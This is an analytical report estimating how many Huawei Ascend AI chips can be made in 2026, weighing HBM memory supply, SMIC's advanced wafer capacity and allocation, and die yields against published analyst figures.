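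The estimate for 950DT chips made with smuggled HBM is the least certain part of the model. Epoch AI looked for unusual increases in the revenue of two distributors, attributed the excess to smuggled memory, and converted it into gigabytes at an assumed price of $15 per GB. It assumed that 80% of this memory went to Huawei. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative and says it should be "treated as a scenario rather than a point estimate". Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that the flow through the same two distributors had already stopped, though they thought there could be others.

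The warning also applies to Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling in 2025, which used the same method and accounts for 150,000 of its 910Cs. Including the 80,000 950DTs, 230,000 units, or about 15% of the 1.5 million, depend on this method.

### The evidence from late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, HBM had become extremely scarce in China. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by the technology news site The Information that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own HBM for its next flagship, the 960DT. Huawei told customers the 960DT would mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. A chip broker in Shenzhen said one unit of HBM3E, presumably a stack, cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier.

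Huawei's request to customers for memory is probably the best evidence that memory is the limit, because a company short of compute dies would gain little from it. If the report is right, Huawei expects to have 960DT dies that it cannot otherwise use. But the 960DT is not a 2026 product, so the request is evidence of what Huawei expects to run short of next, and only indirectly of what limited it this year. TechRadar, quoted by Stan, pointed out that the report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes. Both Korean companies told The Information that they comply with export rules.

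The price of HBM is less specific to Huawei, because every Chinese designer of AI chips wants HBM and memory has become expensive worldwide. Even Nvidia is reducing the memory planned for its flagship chip next year because of cost and limited supply, according to Epoch AI. Still, at $4,000 per stack, the four stacks in each 950DT would cost $16,000, and Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000 for the whole chip. Huawei has since raised its price, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026).

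The new price also weakens Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. At $15 per GB, a 24 GB stack costs $360, which fits the broker's "several hundred dollars" in 2025. At $4,000, the same stack costs about $167 per GB, so the same money buys about an eleventh as much memory. Distributors presumably charge less than a broker at the end of the chain, and the price may have been lower for much of 2026, but 80,000 950DTs on smuggled memory still looks too high.

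CXMT has made progress on HBM3E, but too late to supply Ascend chips in 2026. It has begun making HBM3E in small quantities, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In late October, Reuters reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to start limited production within two months. CXMT's yield was 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. Mass production could follow in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Given Epoch AI's five-month lag, HBM3E that CXMT starts making in late 2026 can't be in a finished Ascend before spring 2027.

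A manufacturer would normally wait until it could sell more than a quarter of what it makes. Two people familiar with the plans told Reuters that CXMT was going ahead anyway because Chinese AI chipmakers could not get enough advanced memory to increase their output.

The quality of the memory may also be a problem. One of the people said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. The 950DT gets 4 terabytes per second from four stacks, so each stack has to deliver about 1 terabyte per second, while standard HBM3 delivers about 0.8. Epoch AI thinks HBM3-class memory is good enough for the 950DT, but CXMT's stacks might have to be at the fast end of that class.

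All this makes it hard to believe that Huawei will finish 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026. Those chips would need 960,000 working stacks, but as late as 25 November no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Eric Xu also said that volume supply of the 950DT would begin only around the end of the year. If Huawei finishes hardly any 950DTs in 2026 and the rest of Epoch AI's estimate is right, the total falls from 1.5 million to about 1.2 million.

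Huawei says it has its own HBM but, as Downing notes, ships it without naming a source. AI Frontiers suggested that CXMT might make it, or that Huawei might make it with partners. If analysts have missed a supplier, Huawei has more HBM than any of these estimates. The request to customers suggests that any such supplier is not making nearly enough.

### What a shortage of HBM can limit

The 950PR is the hardest chip to reconcile with the view that memory is the limit, because it apparently needs no HBM. Epoch AI thinks Huawei designed it this way because CXMT could not make enough HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips at the start of 2026, but could make plenty of LPDDR. Huawei could then save its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which benefits most from the extra bandwidth.

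A general memory shortage could still limit production of the 950PR. At 128 GB each, 750,000 units need 96 million GB, about four times as much as Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 950DTs would need. LPDDR is much easier to make than HBM, but phone and computer makers want it too. Epoch AI also says CXMT may have designed a special memory for Huawei, in which case Huawei could not easily switch to another supplier if CXMT fell behind.

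The 950PR and the 950DT share a compute die, and this greatly weakens the link between HBM and total output. Huawei presumably does not have to decide which of the two a die will become until packaging. If it runs out of HBM, it can use the remaining dies in 950PRs. For the 950 series, the limits are then roughly:

*950PRs + 950DTs ≤ packaging yield × working 950 dies ÷ 2*

*950DTs ≤ packaging yield × HBM available ÷ HBM per unit*

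HBM supply limits only the number of 950DTs. A shortage changes the mix of chips Huawei sells but need not reduce the total, as long as Huawei has enough ordinary memory and customers will take more 950PRs. Demand for 950PRs might be limited, because a data centre that uses them to process prompts still needs other chips to generate answers, and the 950PR is a poor substitute for those. But Huawei had more orders than chips through most of 2026, so it probably did not run out of buyers for 950PRs.

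Huawei could not switch the 910C to LPDDR without redesigning the chip, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026. The view that memory is the limit therefore fits the 910C and the 950DT well, but it fits the other half of the units in Epoch AI's estimate poorly.

Huawei can also make more chips from its HBM by putting less in each one. The same amount of memory is enough for 50% more 950DTs with 96 GB than with 144 GB, but they need 50% more compute dies. Epoch AI also says that if future chips pair more computing power with each gigabyte, Huawei will need more silicon from SMIC, and the bottleneck could move from memory to SMIC's wafers. The 950PR takes this to the extreme, so the bottleneck may already have moved for half of Huawei's planned output.

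Epoch AI's model cannot settle whether memory is the limit, because Epoch AI assumed that HBM would be the binding constraint through 2028 and did not separately estimate how many dies SMIC could make. It acknowledges that if dies or packaging ran short first, its figures for output on Chinese HBM would be upper limits. Its figure of 1.07 million 950s would require 2.14 million working dies, or nearly 2.7 million if a fifth of packages fail, as Epoch AI assumed for the older chips. SMIC has to make all of these dies, because TSMC's leftover dies are for the 910B and 910C.

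## How many advanced wafers SMIC makes and how many Huawei gets

Whether SMIC can make that many dies depends partly on how many 7nm-class wafers it starts each month and how many of those are for Huawei. Outside estimates of its advanced capacity range from under 20,000 to 70,000 wafers a month, or about 4% to 14% of SMIC's total capacity.

### The estimates side by side

The lowest figure comes from Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* (February 2026), in which two people said China was making fewer than 20,000 wafers of relatively advanced chips and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) summarised the article that month. Nikkei gave no unit of time, but Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* took the figure to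 mean wafers started per month at the 7nm and 5nm class. That is almost certainly right, because 20,000 wafers a year would not even cover Huawei's phones.

Five months earlier, Patel and colleagues had estimated that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and called the estimate conservative. Other estimates from 2025 were similar. The investment bank Jefferies expected nearly 50,000 that year, according to The National (2025). The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, heard from industry sources that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 at 7nm by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. CSIS's sources also said SMIC had enough Dutch lithography machines for 85,000 wafers a month, according to a passage quoted on SemiWiki.

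The highest figure for 7nm alone is 70,000 wafers a month, which SMIC was aiming to reach on its N+2 process by the end of 2026, according to *华为43%，寒武11%*, a pseudonymous July 2026 column on the Chinese business site TMTPost. Morgan Stanley counted only wafers for AI chips and estimated 7,000 a month for 2025, according to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.

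| Source | Date of estimate | Wafers per month | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei Asia | February 2026 | under 20,000 | early 2026 | output of advanced chips, all of China |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 45,000, then 60,000 | end of 2025, then 2026 | SMIC's capacity, 7nm and below |
| Jefferies in The National | June 2025 | nearly 50,000 | 2025 | SMIC's "advanced node" capacity |
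| CSIS in Wccftech | March 2025 | 50,000 | end of 2025 | SMIC's target for 7nm |
| CSIS in SemiWiki | December 2024 | 85,000 | none given | what SMIC's lithography machines could support, 14nm to 5nm |
| UBS in Tom's Hardware | by February 2026 | 30,000–50,000 | 2025 | China's capacity at 28nm or 22nm and below |
| TMTPost | July 2026 | 70,000 | end of 2026 | SMIC's target for N+2 |
| Morgan Stanley in Zafar | 2025 | 7,000 | 2025 | SMIC's wafers for AI chips only |

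### How far definitions explain the spread

Some of these figures are compatible. The 85,000 includes 14nm production and is based only on lithography machines, but a working line also needs equipment for etching, deposition and inspection. According to Tom's Hardware, Zhao said SMIC had bought some key machines before it could get the supporting ones, so some of the key machines might not form production lines in 2026.

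The UBS range is harder to interpret and is limited evidence, because it could be either total capacity or capacity added each year. If it is a total for everything at 28nm and below, then 7nm capacity must be considerably smaller than 30,000 to 50,000, as Tom's Hardware concluded. But UBS's quoted words refer only to "advanced" fabs, and to a "capacity expansion" of 50,000 to 60,000 in 2026 "from" 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025, so UBS may have meant annual additions. That reading fits better with UBS's statement in the same note that China was aiming for 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027.

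The 70,000 is a year-end target, so it could be consistent with a much lower figure in February, but it still looks too high. Zhao expected SMIC to add monthly capacity for about 40,000 300 mm wafers in 2026 across all its processes. SMIC's quarterly figures show total monthly capacity growing by only about 17,000 wafers between the first quarter and the third. SMIC could also have converted older lines to 7nm, but Zhao did not describe any such conversion.

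The real disagreement is between Nikkei's sources and Patel and colleagues. Both counted 7nm and below, for dates a couple of months apart. Nikkei's figure should be higher because it covers all of China, but it is less than half of Patel and colleagues' figure. Other Chinese plants explain almost none of this gap. Hua Hong has since started making 7nm chips, but Reuters's sources expected only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

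The figures may differ because Patel and colleagues estimated capacity and Nikkei's sources described output. A line's output falls below its capacity when machines break down or wait for parts. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) reports that SMIC has difficulty importing spare parts and that its switch to Chinese-made tools has made its lines less stable. One of Nikkei Asia's sources said that the main bottleneck was still "the quality and quantity of the output". But both figures can be right only if SMIC's 7nm lines are producing less than half of what they could while customers queue for wafers. It seems more likely that at least one figure is wrong.

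### Huawei's phones and servers

The estimates can also be checked against how SMIC's customers could have used the wafers. Huawei's phones are probably the largest use. Patel and colleagues wrote that Ascend got a relatively small share of SMIC's capacity because phone processors, which are smaller and easier to make, were better business. According to Nikkei Asia, SMIC makes both the Kirin 9030 phone processor and the latest Ascends on N+3, so the two products compete directly for that capacity.

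The Kirin 9020, a slightly older phone processor, measures 137 mm² according to Epoch AI, so about 460 dies fit on a wafer. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year. If it needs 40 million processors a year and 70% of the dies work (a yield that Epoch AI assumed for illustration), the phones take about 10,000 wafers a month. If it needs 60 million and only half the dies work, they take almost 22,000.

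Adding Morgan Stanley's 7,000 for AI chips gives a total of about 17,000 to 29,000 wafers a month in 2025. Nikkei's figure is near the bottom of that range, and 45,000 is well above it. This is only moderate evidence against Patel and colleagues, because their figure was a rate for the end of the year, and SMIC would have averaged less over all of 2025. A rate of 20,000 to 35,000 wafers a month seems most likely for the first half of 2026. That period matters most for this year's Ascends because, if JP Morgan's eight-month estimate is right, hardly any wafers started after April can become finished units in 2026.

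Huawei could also make more Ascends by using some of its phone processor wafers for them. Patel and colleagues thought this would do little harm to China, because rivals such as Oppo and Xiaomi can still have their phone processors made at TSMC. But Huawei would lose phone sales, and nothing suggests that it has done this on a large scale. Its 2026 phone processor may need more silicon, because it is the first Kirin with part of its logic stacked in two layers, according to Epoch AI, and both layers have to work.

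It is less clear who makes Huawei's Kunpeng server processors. Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was still getting them from TSMC, and was using shell companies to get the switches that link Ascends together from TSMC too. They warned that if SMIC had to make the networking chips, Ascend would get significantly fewer wafers. The TMTPost columnist wrote that SMIC makes all of Huawei's Kunpengs. If that is true, or if TSMC has since cut off these supplies, each new Ascend server needs SMIC wafers for Kunpengs, switches or both, as well as for the Ascends themselves.

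### Cambricon and the other customers

Cambricon, Huawei's largest domestic rival in AI chips, aimed to deliver about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Up to 300,000 were to be its best models, the Siyuan 590 and 690, which SMIC makes on its N+2 process. ByteDance accounts for more than half of Cambricon's orders.

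Many analysts expected Cambricon to miss the target. TrendForce thought competition for N+2 wafers could sharply limit the increase, and large-scale production of the 690 might slip to the second half of the year. JP Morgan expected SMIC to make 300,000 to 350,000 large dies for Cambricon in 2026, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*.

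Even if Cambricon made all 500,000 chips, it would not take many wafers from Huawei. Bloomberg reported that only about 20% of Cambricon's largest dies worked, and Morgan Stanley calculated that 78 dies of the 910B's size fit on a wafer. If every Cambricon chip used one die of that size, with a 20% yield, 500,000 chips would require about 2,700 wafers a month. The actual number would probably be lower, because 200,000 of the chips were to be other models and the 20% yield applies only to the largest dies.

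Many other firms are in line for SMIC's advanced wafers, but most are small. TrendForce lists Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Biren, Moore Threads and MetaX among those that use N+2 for their best products. The TMTPost columnist put the combined 2025 sales of Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX and Iluvatar at 258,000 cards, compared with 812,000 for Huawei. The Huawei figure is close to the estimates by Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI, so the columnist had at least some good data. T-Head and Kunlunxin could matter more than the start-ups because their parent companies can buy large numbers of chips. According to the columnist, T-Head has brought orders back from TSMC, and Kunlunxin is moving production from Samsung to SMIC.

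Hygon sells both AI chips and server processors. According to Nikkei Asia, its AI chip revenue in the first three quarters of 2025 was 2.74 billion yuan (about $384 million), up 45% from a year earlier. Hygon and Huawei are the leading suppliers of processors for a government programme to replace foreign computers, so Hygon has political reasons to expect wafers even if its AI chip sales alone might not justify them.

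These companies mostly want N+2 wafers, while SMIC makes the 950 on N+3. SMIC can presumably use many of the same machines for both, so their orders can still limit Huawei's supply of 950s. But if SMIC turned Cambricon away, it could not simply replace each Cambricon wafer with a 950 wafer, because N+3 needs finer patterns and probably more machine time per wafer. The 910C is more exposed to competition from these companies than the 950 is, because its SMIC-made dies come from N+2.

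### Who decides

The Chinese government influences who gets SMIC's wafers. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the authorities had begun to intervene in how SMIC distributed its output and were trying to give Huawei priority. Two of Nikkei Asia's sources said that central and local governments played key roles in deciding how much capacity each chip designer received. Nikkei's sources ranked Huawei first in the order of support, followed by Cambricon, T-Head, the server maker Sugon, and then firms such as Moore Threads and MetaX.

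Huawei was also SMIC's largest 7nm customer in 2025, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*. Zhao's remark about honouring long-term commitments first is consistent with all of this. In November, Zhao said that SMIC had adjusted its allocation because demand from Chinese customers was growing faster than overall demand, according to Ma. But Zhao was talking about the whole company, and Chinese customers already provided 90.8% of its revenue, so his statement is weak evidence about 7nm allocation.

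The TMTPost columnist says Huawei has a five-year agreement with SMIC, and that its engineers worked beside SMIC's production lines for three years and supplied over 60% of the test data SMIC used to improve N+2. The columnist also says Cambricon gets wafers partly because the Beijing government has invested in SMIC's Beijing plants and wants to support a local company. This account is plausible, and its emphasis on local governments agrees with Nikkei's reporting, but the columnist names no source.

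Huawei's priority is good evidence that it loses few wafers to rivals. It also suggests that Huawei can't gain many by displacing them, since they get so few. Taking all of Cambricon's wafers would give Huawei perhaps 2,000 or 3,000 more a month, while moving half of its phone production to Ascend would free at least 5,000.

### The 43% figure

According to a TMTPost columnist, Huawei gets 43% of SMIC's N+2 capacity, or 15,000 wafers a month, and Cambricon gets 9% to 11%, or 3,000 to 4,000. The columnist also estimated that demand for Chinese AI chips would be about 4.2 million in 2026 and that SMIC could supply at most 2.6 million.

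These numbers contradict each other. The columnist cites a total of 70,000 wafers, but 15,000 is only 21% of that. Both companies' shares imply a total of about 35,000. The columnist may have calculated the shares from SMIC's capacity at the time but given its year-end target as the total. A doubling from 35,000 to 70,000 would match the *Financial Times* report that SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity in 2026, but nothing in the column confirms this guess.

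The supply figure of 2.6 million chips a year is also doubtful. At 70,000 wafers a month, it means about three chips per wafer. A wafer has room for 39 pairs of 910B dies, and the columnist says yields passed 50% in 2025, so each wafer should give about 20 chips before packaging losses. Even at 35,000 wafers a month, the figure means only about six chips per wafer. It could be right if most of the wafers went to phone and server chips, but the columnist discusses the line as if AI chip designers shared all of it. The columnist's figures for Cambricon are also inconsistent. An 11% share of 2.6 million chips is 286,000, but the columnist says Cambricon can make up to 500,000. The columnist also gives Cambricon a separate 30,000 wafers a month of "7nm+" capacity, which is more than Nikkei's figure for the whole country.

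The columnist cites The Information for a detail about Kunlunxin but gives no source for the wafer shares or the supply and demand figures, which don't appear to be in any public broker research. The column begins with an anecdote about a chief executive who is given an invented name. Liang and Li, who published four days later, also counted 15 chipmakers in the queue, but the two pieces may share a source, so the match adds little evidence.

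Still, the figure of 15,000 wafers for Huawei could be right. If it includes phone processors, which need at least 10,000 by the calculation above, at most 5,000 are left for Ascend. If it covers only Ascend, it is twice Morgan Stanley's figure for all AI chips in 2025.

The other estimates give a similarly wide range. If phones take 10,000 wafers a month and Cambricon and everyone else take 5,000, Ascend gets 5,000 when SMIC starts 20,000 and 20,000 when it starts 35,000. Patel and colleagues thought 20,000 was the most that Ascend could need. The lower figure is more consistent with JP Morgan's forecast. According to 3DTested, the bank's analysts expected Huawei to get 800,000 to 850,000 dies from Chinese plants in 2026, counted as 700 mm² each. The same area of silicon would yield about 1.4 to 1.5 million of the 950's smaller dies, enough for roughly 700,000 units before any packaging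 losses. Epoch AI's estimate is much higher, at 1.07 million 950s. However, JP Morgan made its forecast in 2025, before Huawei had announced how it would use the smaller die.

### The dies that TSMC made

TSMC made the 2.9 million dies that Patel and colleagues counted, so they use none of SMIC's wafers. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7nm wafers through a shell company, Sophgo. The analyst Lennart Heim also estimated the stock at about 3 million dies, according to 3DTested. US officials gave CSIS a lower figure of more than 2 million, according to the report quoted on SemiWiki.

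A teardown confirms that Huawei used them. Epoch AI notes that the dismantled 910C contained compute dies from TSMC. Teardowns cover only a few chips, so they can't confirm McGuire's suspicion that TSMC made the dies in every 910C. They also can't show whether SMIC made very few 910 dies or Huawei used up its TSMC dies first and stored SMIC's.

Patel and colleagues' forecast requires the second explanation. They expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025. Huawei needed only about 1.5 million for the units they expected it to finish, and it still had TSMC dies to use. If they were right, Huawei entered 2026 with a large stock of SMIC's 910 dies, and a wafer shortage could not have limited 910C output. But it would be odd for Huawei to use so many scarce wafers on dies it had no memory for when it could have made phone processors instead. Bloomberg's lower figure of at most 1 million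 dies, including stock, also suggests that SMIC made far fewer than 2.5 million.

Huawei had roughly 1 million TSMC dies left for 2026, judging by the chips it had already built. Epoch AI counts 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, which would have used 1.9 million of the 2.9 million dies if a fifth of packages fail. The remaining dies are enough for 400,000 more 910Cs, close to the 430,000 that Epoch AI expects in 2026 based on memory supply alone.

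The match depends on uncertain inputs. Epoch AI's count covers only late 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's output for all of 2024 at 507,000 units, mostly 910Bs. With their figures for both years and the same packaging losses, about 440,000 of TSMC's dies would be left for 2026, enough for some 180,000 910Cs. With CSIS's figure of 2 million dies, almost none might be left. All three results assume that SMIC supplied no dies for the earlier chips. If it did supply some, more of TSMC's dies would be left.

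Huawei therefore probably still had TSMC dies at the start of the year, and Patel and colleagues reasonably expected them to run out around June. If Huawei had as many as 1 million, it could build nearly all of its 2026 910Cs from them and use SMIC's Ascend wafers for the 950. If it had almost none, and no SMIC-made dies in storage either, SMIC would have to supply more than a million large dies for 430,000 910Cs, on top of the 2 million or more that the 950s need.

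## How many working chips a wafer gives

To supply dies for 1.07 million Ascend 950s, SMIC would need about 4,400 wafers a month if defects are as common as Epoch AI assumed in one of its examples, and about 12,500 if they are twice as common. SMIC could plausibly allocate close to either number of wafers to Ascend, so yield matters about as much as capacity. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and the public evidence consists of leaks, brokers' estimates and teardowns.

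### Printing 7nm-class circuits without EUV

SMIC prints its finest layers with DUV machines that shine 193 nm light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern. One exposure can print parallel lines that repeat about every 80 nm, a distance called the pitch. The tightest wires in an N+3 chip have a pitch of 32.5 nm.

Chipmakers can print lines closer together than a single exposure allows by splitting the pattern between several masks and exposing them in turn. The second set of lines lands in the gaps between the first. If the second exposure is misaligned by a few nanometres, some gaps come out too narrow and others too wide.

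For the tightest layers, chipmakers usually print widely spaced lines, coat the sides of each line with a thin film, and then etch the line away. This leaves two strips of film for each line, which halves the pitch (the distance from one line to the next). Repeating the process halves it again. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) inferred from cross-sections that SMIC makes its transistors' fins (thin ridges of silicon that carry the current) by printing lines at a 128 nm pitch and halving it twice, to about 32 nm. The strips align themselves with the printed lines, but they are continuous, so SMIC has to cut them to length with further exposures that must be accurately aligned.

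The exposures themselves may not take SMIC much time. A modern DUV machine can expose around 6,000 wafers a day, so it can finish about 1,500 a day on a layer that needs four passes. Early EUV machines also exposed about 1,500 a day. But each additional pass also requires coating, etching, cleaning and inspection, and those steps need other machines, some of which SMIC has struggled to buy. The extra steps are probably part of why SMIC takes so much longer than TSMC to finish a chip. The additional masks and machine time also make each wafer more expensive.

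The extra steps also lower the yield, because any of them can leave a particle or a misplaced edge. As an illustration, if a process had 100 extra steps and each ruined 0.5% of the dies, together they would ruin about 39%. Placement errors get worse as chipmakers push DUV further, according to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*.

### N+2, N+3 and the Kirin 9030

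SMIC has made Huawei's phone processors on its N+2 process since 2023. The first known chip made on N+3 was the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. Ahmad and Wagner took the chip apart in June 2026 and compared it with a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6, a 7nm-class process that uses EUV for some layers.

| | N+2 | N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | about 93 million | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |
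| Distance between transistor gates | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard logic cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Tightest wire pitch | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |

The density for N+2 is a rough calculation from its gate spacing and cell height. Each shrank by about 9.5% in N+3, which makes N+3 about 22% denser.

N+3 is therefore slightly denser than N6, but it is harder to make. Ahmad and Wagner found that the most tightly spaced wires need quadruple patterning on N+3 but only double patterning on N6. The next wiring layers on N+3 are already at the limit of double patterning. The grooves that hold the most tightly spaced wires also narrow noticeably towards the bottom, partly because they are so deep and close together.

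TechInsights' Rajesh Krishnamurthy also expected N+3 to face "significant yield challenges" because of the spacing of its finest wires, according to 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. TechInsights apparently saw less improvement in the transistors than Ahmad and Wagner measured, but both firms found that SMIC had placed the wires much closer together.

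A teardown is limited evidence about yield because it covers only chips that passed SMIC's tests. The Kirin 9030 shows that SMIC can make N+3 dies of about 140 mm² in large enough numbers for a flagship phone, but a teardown would find the same chip whether the yield was 50% or 80%.

It is also a much smaller chip than an Ascend. In March, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted that N+3 would not be viable for AI chips because their much larger dies would have low yields. Huawei began mass production of the 950PR on N+3 that month, so the prediction was too strong if it meant that SMIC could not make such chips at all. The chips could still make little commercial sense, and Huawei might make them anyway because it has few alternatives and the government wants them whatever they cost. By May, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) was more optimistic,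 saying that smaller dies joined by advanced packaging could bring reasonable yields and large volumes. The 950 has roughly this design.

### What the published yields count

Published yields for Ascend chips range from 20% to more than 50%, perhaps partly because they cover different production steps. Suppose 40% of 910C dies work and 75% of packaged 910Cs pass their final test. Then 30% of the dies SMIC makes end up in a chip that Huawei can sell, and someone could report the yield as 40%, 75% or 30%.

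The best-known figure comes from the Financial Times, which reported in February 2025 that Huawei had raised the yield of its latest AI chips to nearly 40%, from 20% a year earlier. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) adds that this made the Ascend line profitable for the first time and that Huawei was aiming for 60%. According to Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 910C Chip Reportedly Achieves Yield Rates Equal To NVIDIA H100*, the newspaper defined yield as the percentage of functional chips made on the production line, which could mean dies or finished units.

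CSIS disagreed two weeks later, citing industry sources who put SMIC's yield on advanced chips at only about 20% and blamed a lack of equipment, according to Fortune. The clearest figure for packaging also came from CSIS, whose sources said roughly 75% of 910Cs survived the process, Wccftech reported.

In May 2025 the Japanese broker Mizuho estimated a yield of about 30% for the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). If Mizuho counted finished units and the Financial Times's sources counted dies, both figures could be right, since 75% of 40% is 30%. But TechNode doesn't make clear what Mizuho counted, so the match may be a coincidence.

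Morgan Stanley's figure is easier to interpret because the bank also estimated how many 910B dies fit on a wafer. It expected the 910B's yield to be 30% in 2025 and 70% by 2027, according to Zafar, who was working from part of a report posted on social media.

An older Korean report was more pessimistic, but translation may have distorted it. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* pointed out that some automatic translations said four out of five 910Bs were unusable, while others said only that they had defects. Huawei could still sell many defective chips by turning off the faulty parts. Tom's Hardware doubted that the yield was 20% because production at that yield would make no financial sense. That isn't a strong objection, since Huawei could not legally buy the dies elsewhere.

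| Source | Date | Yield | Chip | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean report in Tom's Hardware | 2024 | 20%, or 80% with defects | 910B | dies or chips, some perhaps saleable |
| Financial Times in TrendForce | February 2025 | nearly 40% | latest Ascends | unclear |
| CSIS in Fortune | March 2025 | about 20% | SMIC's advanced chips | probably dies |
| CSIS in Wccftech | March 2025 | about 75% | 910C | packaged chips |
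| Mizuho in TechNode | May 2025 | about 30% | 910C | unclear |
| Morgan Stanley in Zafar | 2025 | 30%, rising to 70% by 2027 | 910B | dies |
| Bloomberg in Tom's Hardware | late 2025 | about 20% | Cambricon's largest | dies |
| TMTPost columnist | July 2026 | over 50% in 2025 | N+2 chips | unclear |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 80% (assumed) | Ascends | packaged chips |

Morgan Stanley's estimate is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's reporting. If SMIC processed 7,000 AI wafers a month throughout 2025, with 78 dies on each and a 30% yield, it made about 2 million working dies. Bloomberg's sources expected Huawei to have at most 1 million that year, including dies already in stock. At 7,000 wafers a month, their figure would imply a yield of about 15% or less. Morgan Stanley may have meant a rate that SMIC reached only late in the year, or the figure from Bloomberg's sources may have been too low.

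A die yield of 20% to 40% seems most likely for the 910 series in 2025. It has probably improved since, because SMIC has had another year of practice on N+2. But SMIC makes the 950 on N+3, and none of the estimates in the table is specifically for N+3.

### Why Huawei shrank the die

The usual way to estimate yield for a new die size is to assume that fatal defects fall on a wafer at random. A die with area *A* then has an average of *A* × *D* fatal defects, where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. The probability that it has none is:

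*yield = exp(−area × defect density)*

Yield falls exponentially as die area increases. If half of all dies work at one area, a quarter work at twice that area.

Epoch AI's illustrative 70% yield for the 137 mm² Kirin 9020 implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, an 800 mm² die, close to the largest a lithography machine can print, would have a yield of 12%. The results below use the same density for the two Ascend generations. The number of sites comes from a standard approximation that subtracts the incomplete dies at the wafer's edge.

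| Illustrative example | 910C | 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute dies per unit | 2 | 2 |
| Area of each die | about 665 mm² | about 400 mm² |
| Die sites per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Die yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Units per wafer, before packaging losses | 7 | 25 |

A wafer gives three and a half times as many working 950s as 910Cs, because 80% more 950 dies fit on it and each is twice as likely to work.

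The 665 mm² die made more sense when Huawei could get it from TSMC, which has much better yields. If Huawei had kept that size, 750,000 units would take almost 8,800 SMIC wafers a month in this example, compared with about 2,500 at 400 mm².

The 950 performs worse than the 910C, but by less than the change in area suggests, because N+3 is denser. A 400 mm² die on N+3 can hold about as many transistors as 490 mm² on N+2. By Epoch AI's measure, a 950 does about half as much arithmetic as an Nvidia H100, and a 910C about four-fifths as much. The twenty-five 950s from one wafer therefore match about 13 H100s, while the seven 910Cs from one wafer match about 6, so Huawei gets roughly twice as much computing power from each wafer by making the 950.

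A 200 mm² die would have a higher yield, about 59%, but each unit would need four of them. Huawei would have to use more silicon for the connections between dies, and each package would have more parts that could fail. Two 400 mm² dies may be a reasonable compromise, although Huawei hasn't explained the choice.

The 70% yield is an assumption. It implies an 18% yield for a 910C die, slightly below the 20% to 40% that most sources reported. Those reported yields correspond to between 0.14 and 0.24 defects per square centimetre, so the example is slightly pessimistic for N+2. At those defect densities, 38% to 58% of Ascend 950 dies would work. But N+3 is newer and has more closely spaced wires, so its defect density could easily be higher than N+2's.

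### How many wafers the 2026 chips need

At 50 working dies per wafer, the target of 750,000 950PRs takes about 30,000 wafers over the year, or 2,500 a month. (This is still the illustrative example, and the precision of its results shouldn't be taken seriously.)

If SMIC made every die for Epoch AI's full mix of 1.5 million units, it would need about 8,600 wafers a month. More than half of those wafers would go to 910Cs, which make up less than a third of the units. If a fifth of the packages failed, SMIC would need to process nearly 11,000 wafers a month.

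| Wafers per month | Example | With 80% packaging yield | Twice the defects | Twice the defects and 80% packaging yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750,000 950PRs | 2,500 | 3,100 | 7,000 | 8,700 |
| All 1.07 million 950s | 3,500 | 4,400 | 10,000 | 12,500 |
| Full mix of 1.5 million units | 8,600 | 10,700 | 38,000 | 48,000 |

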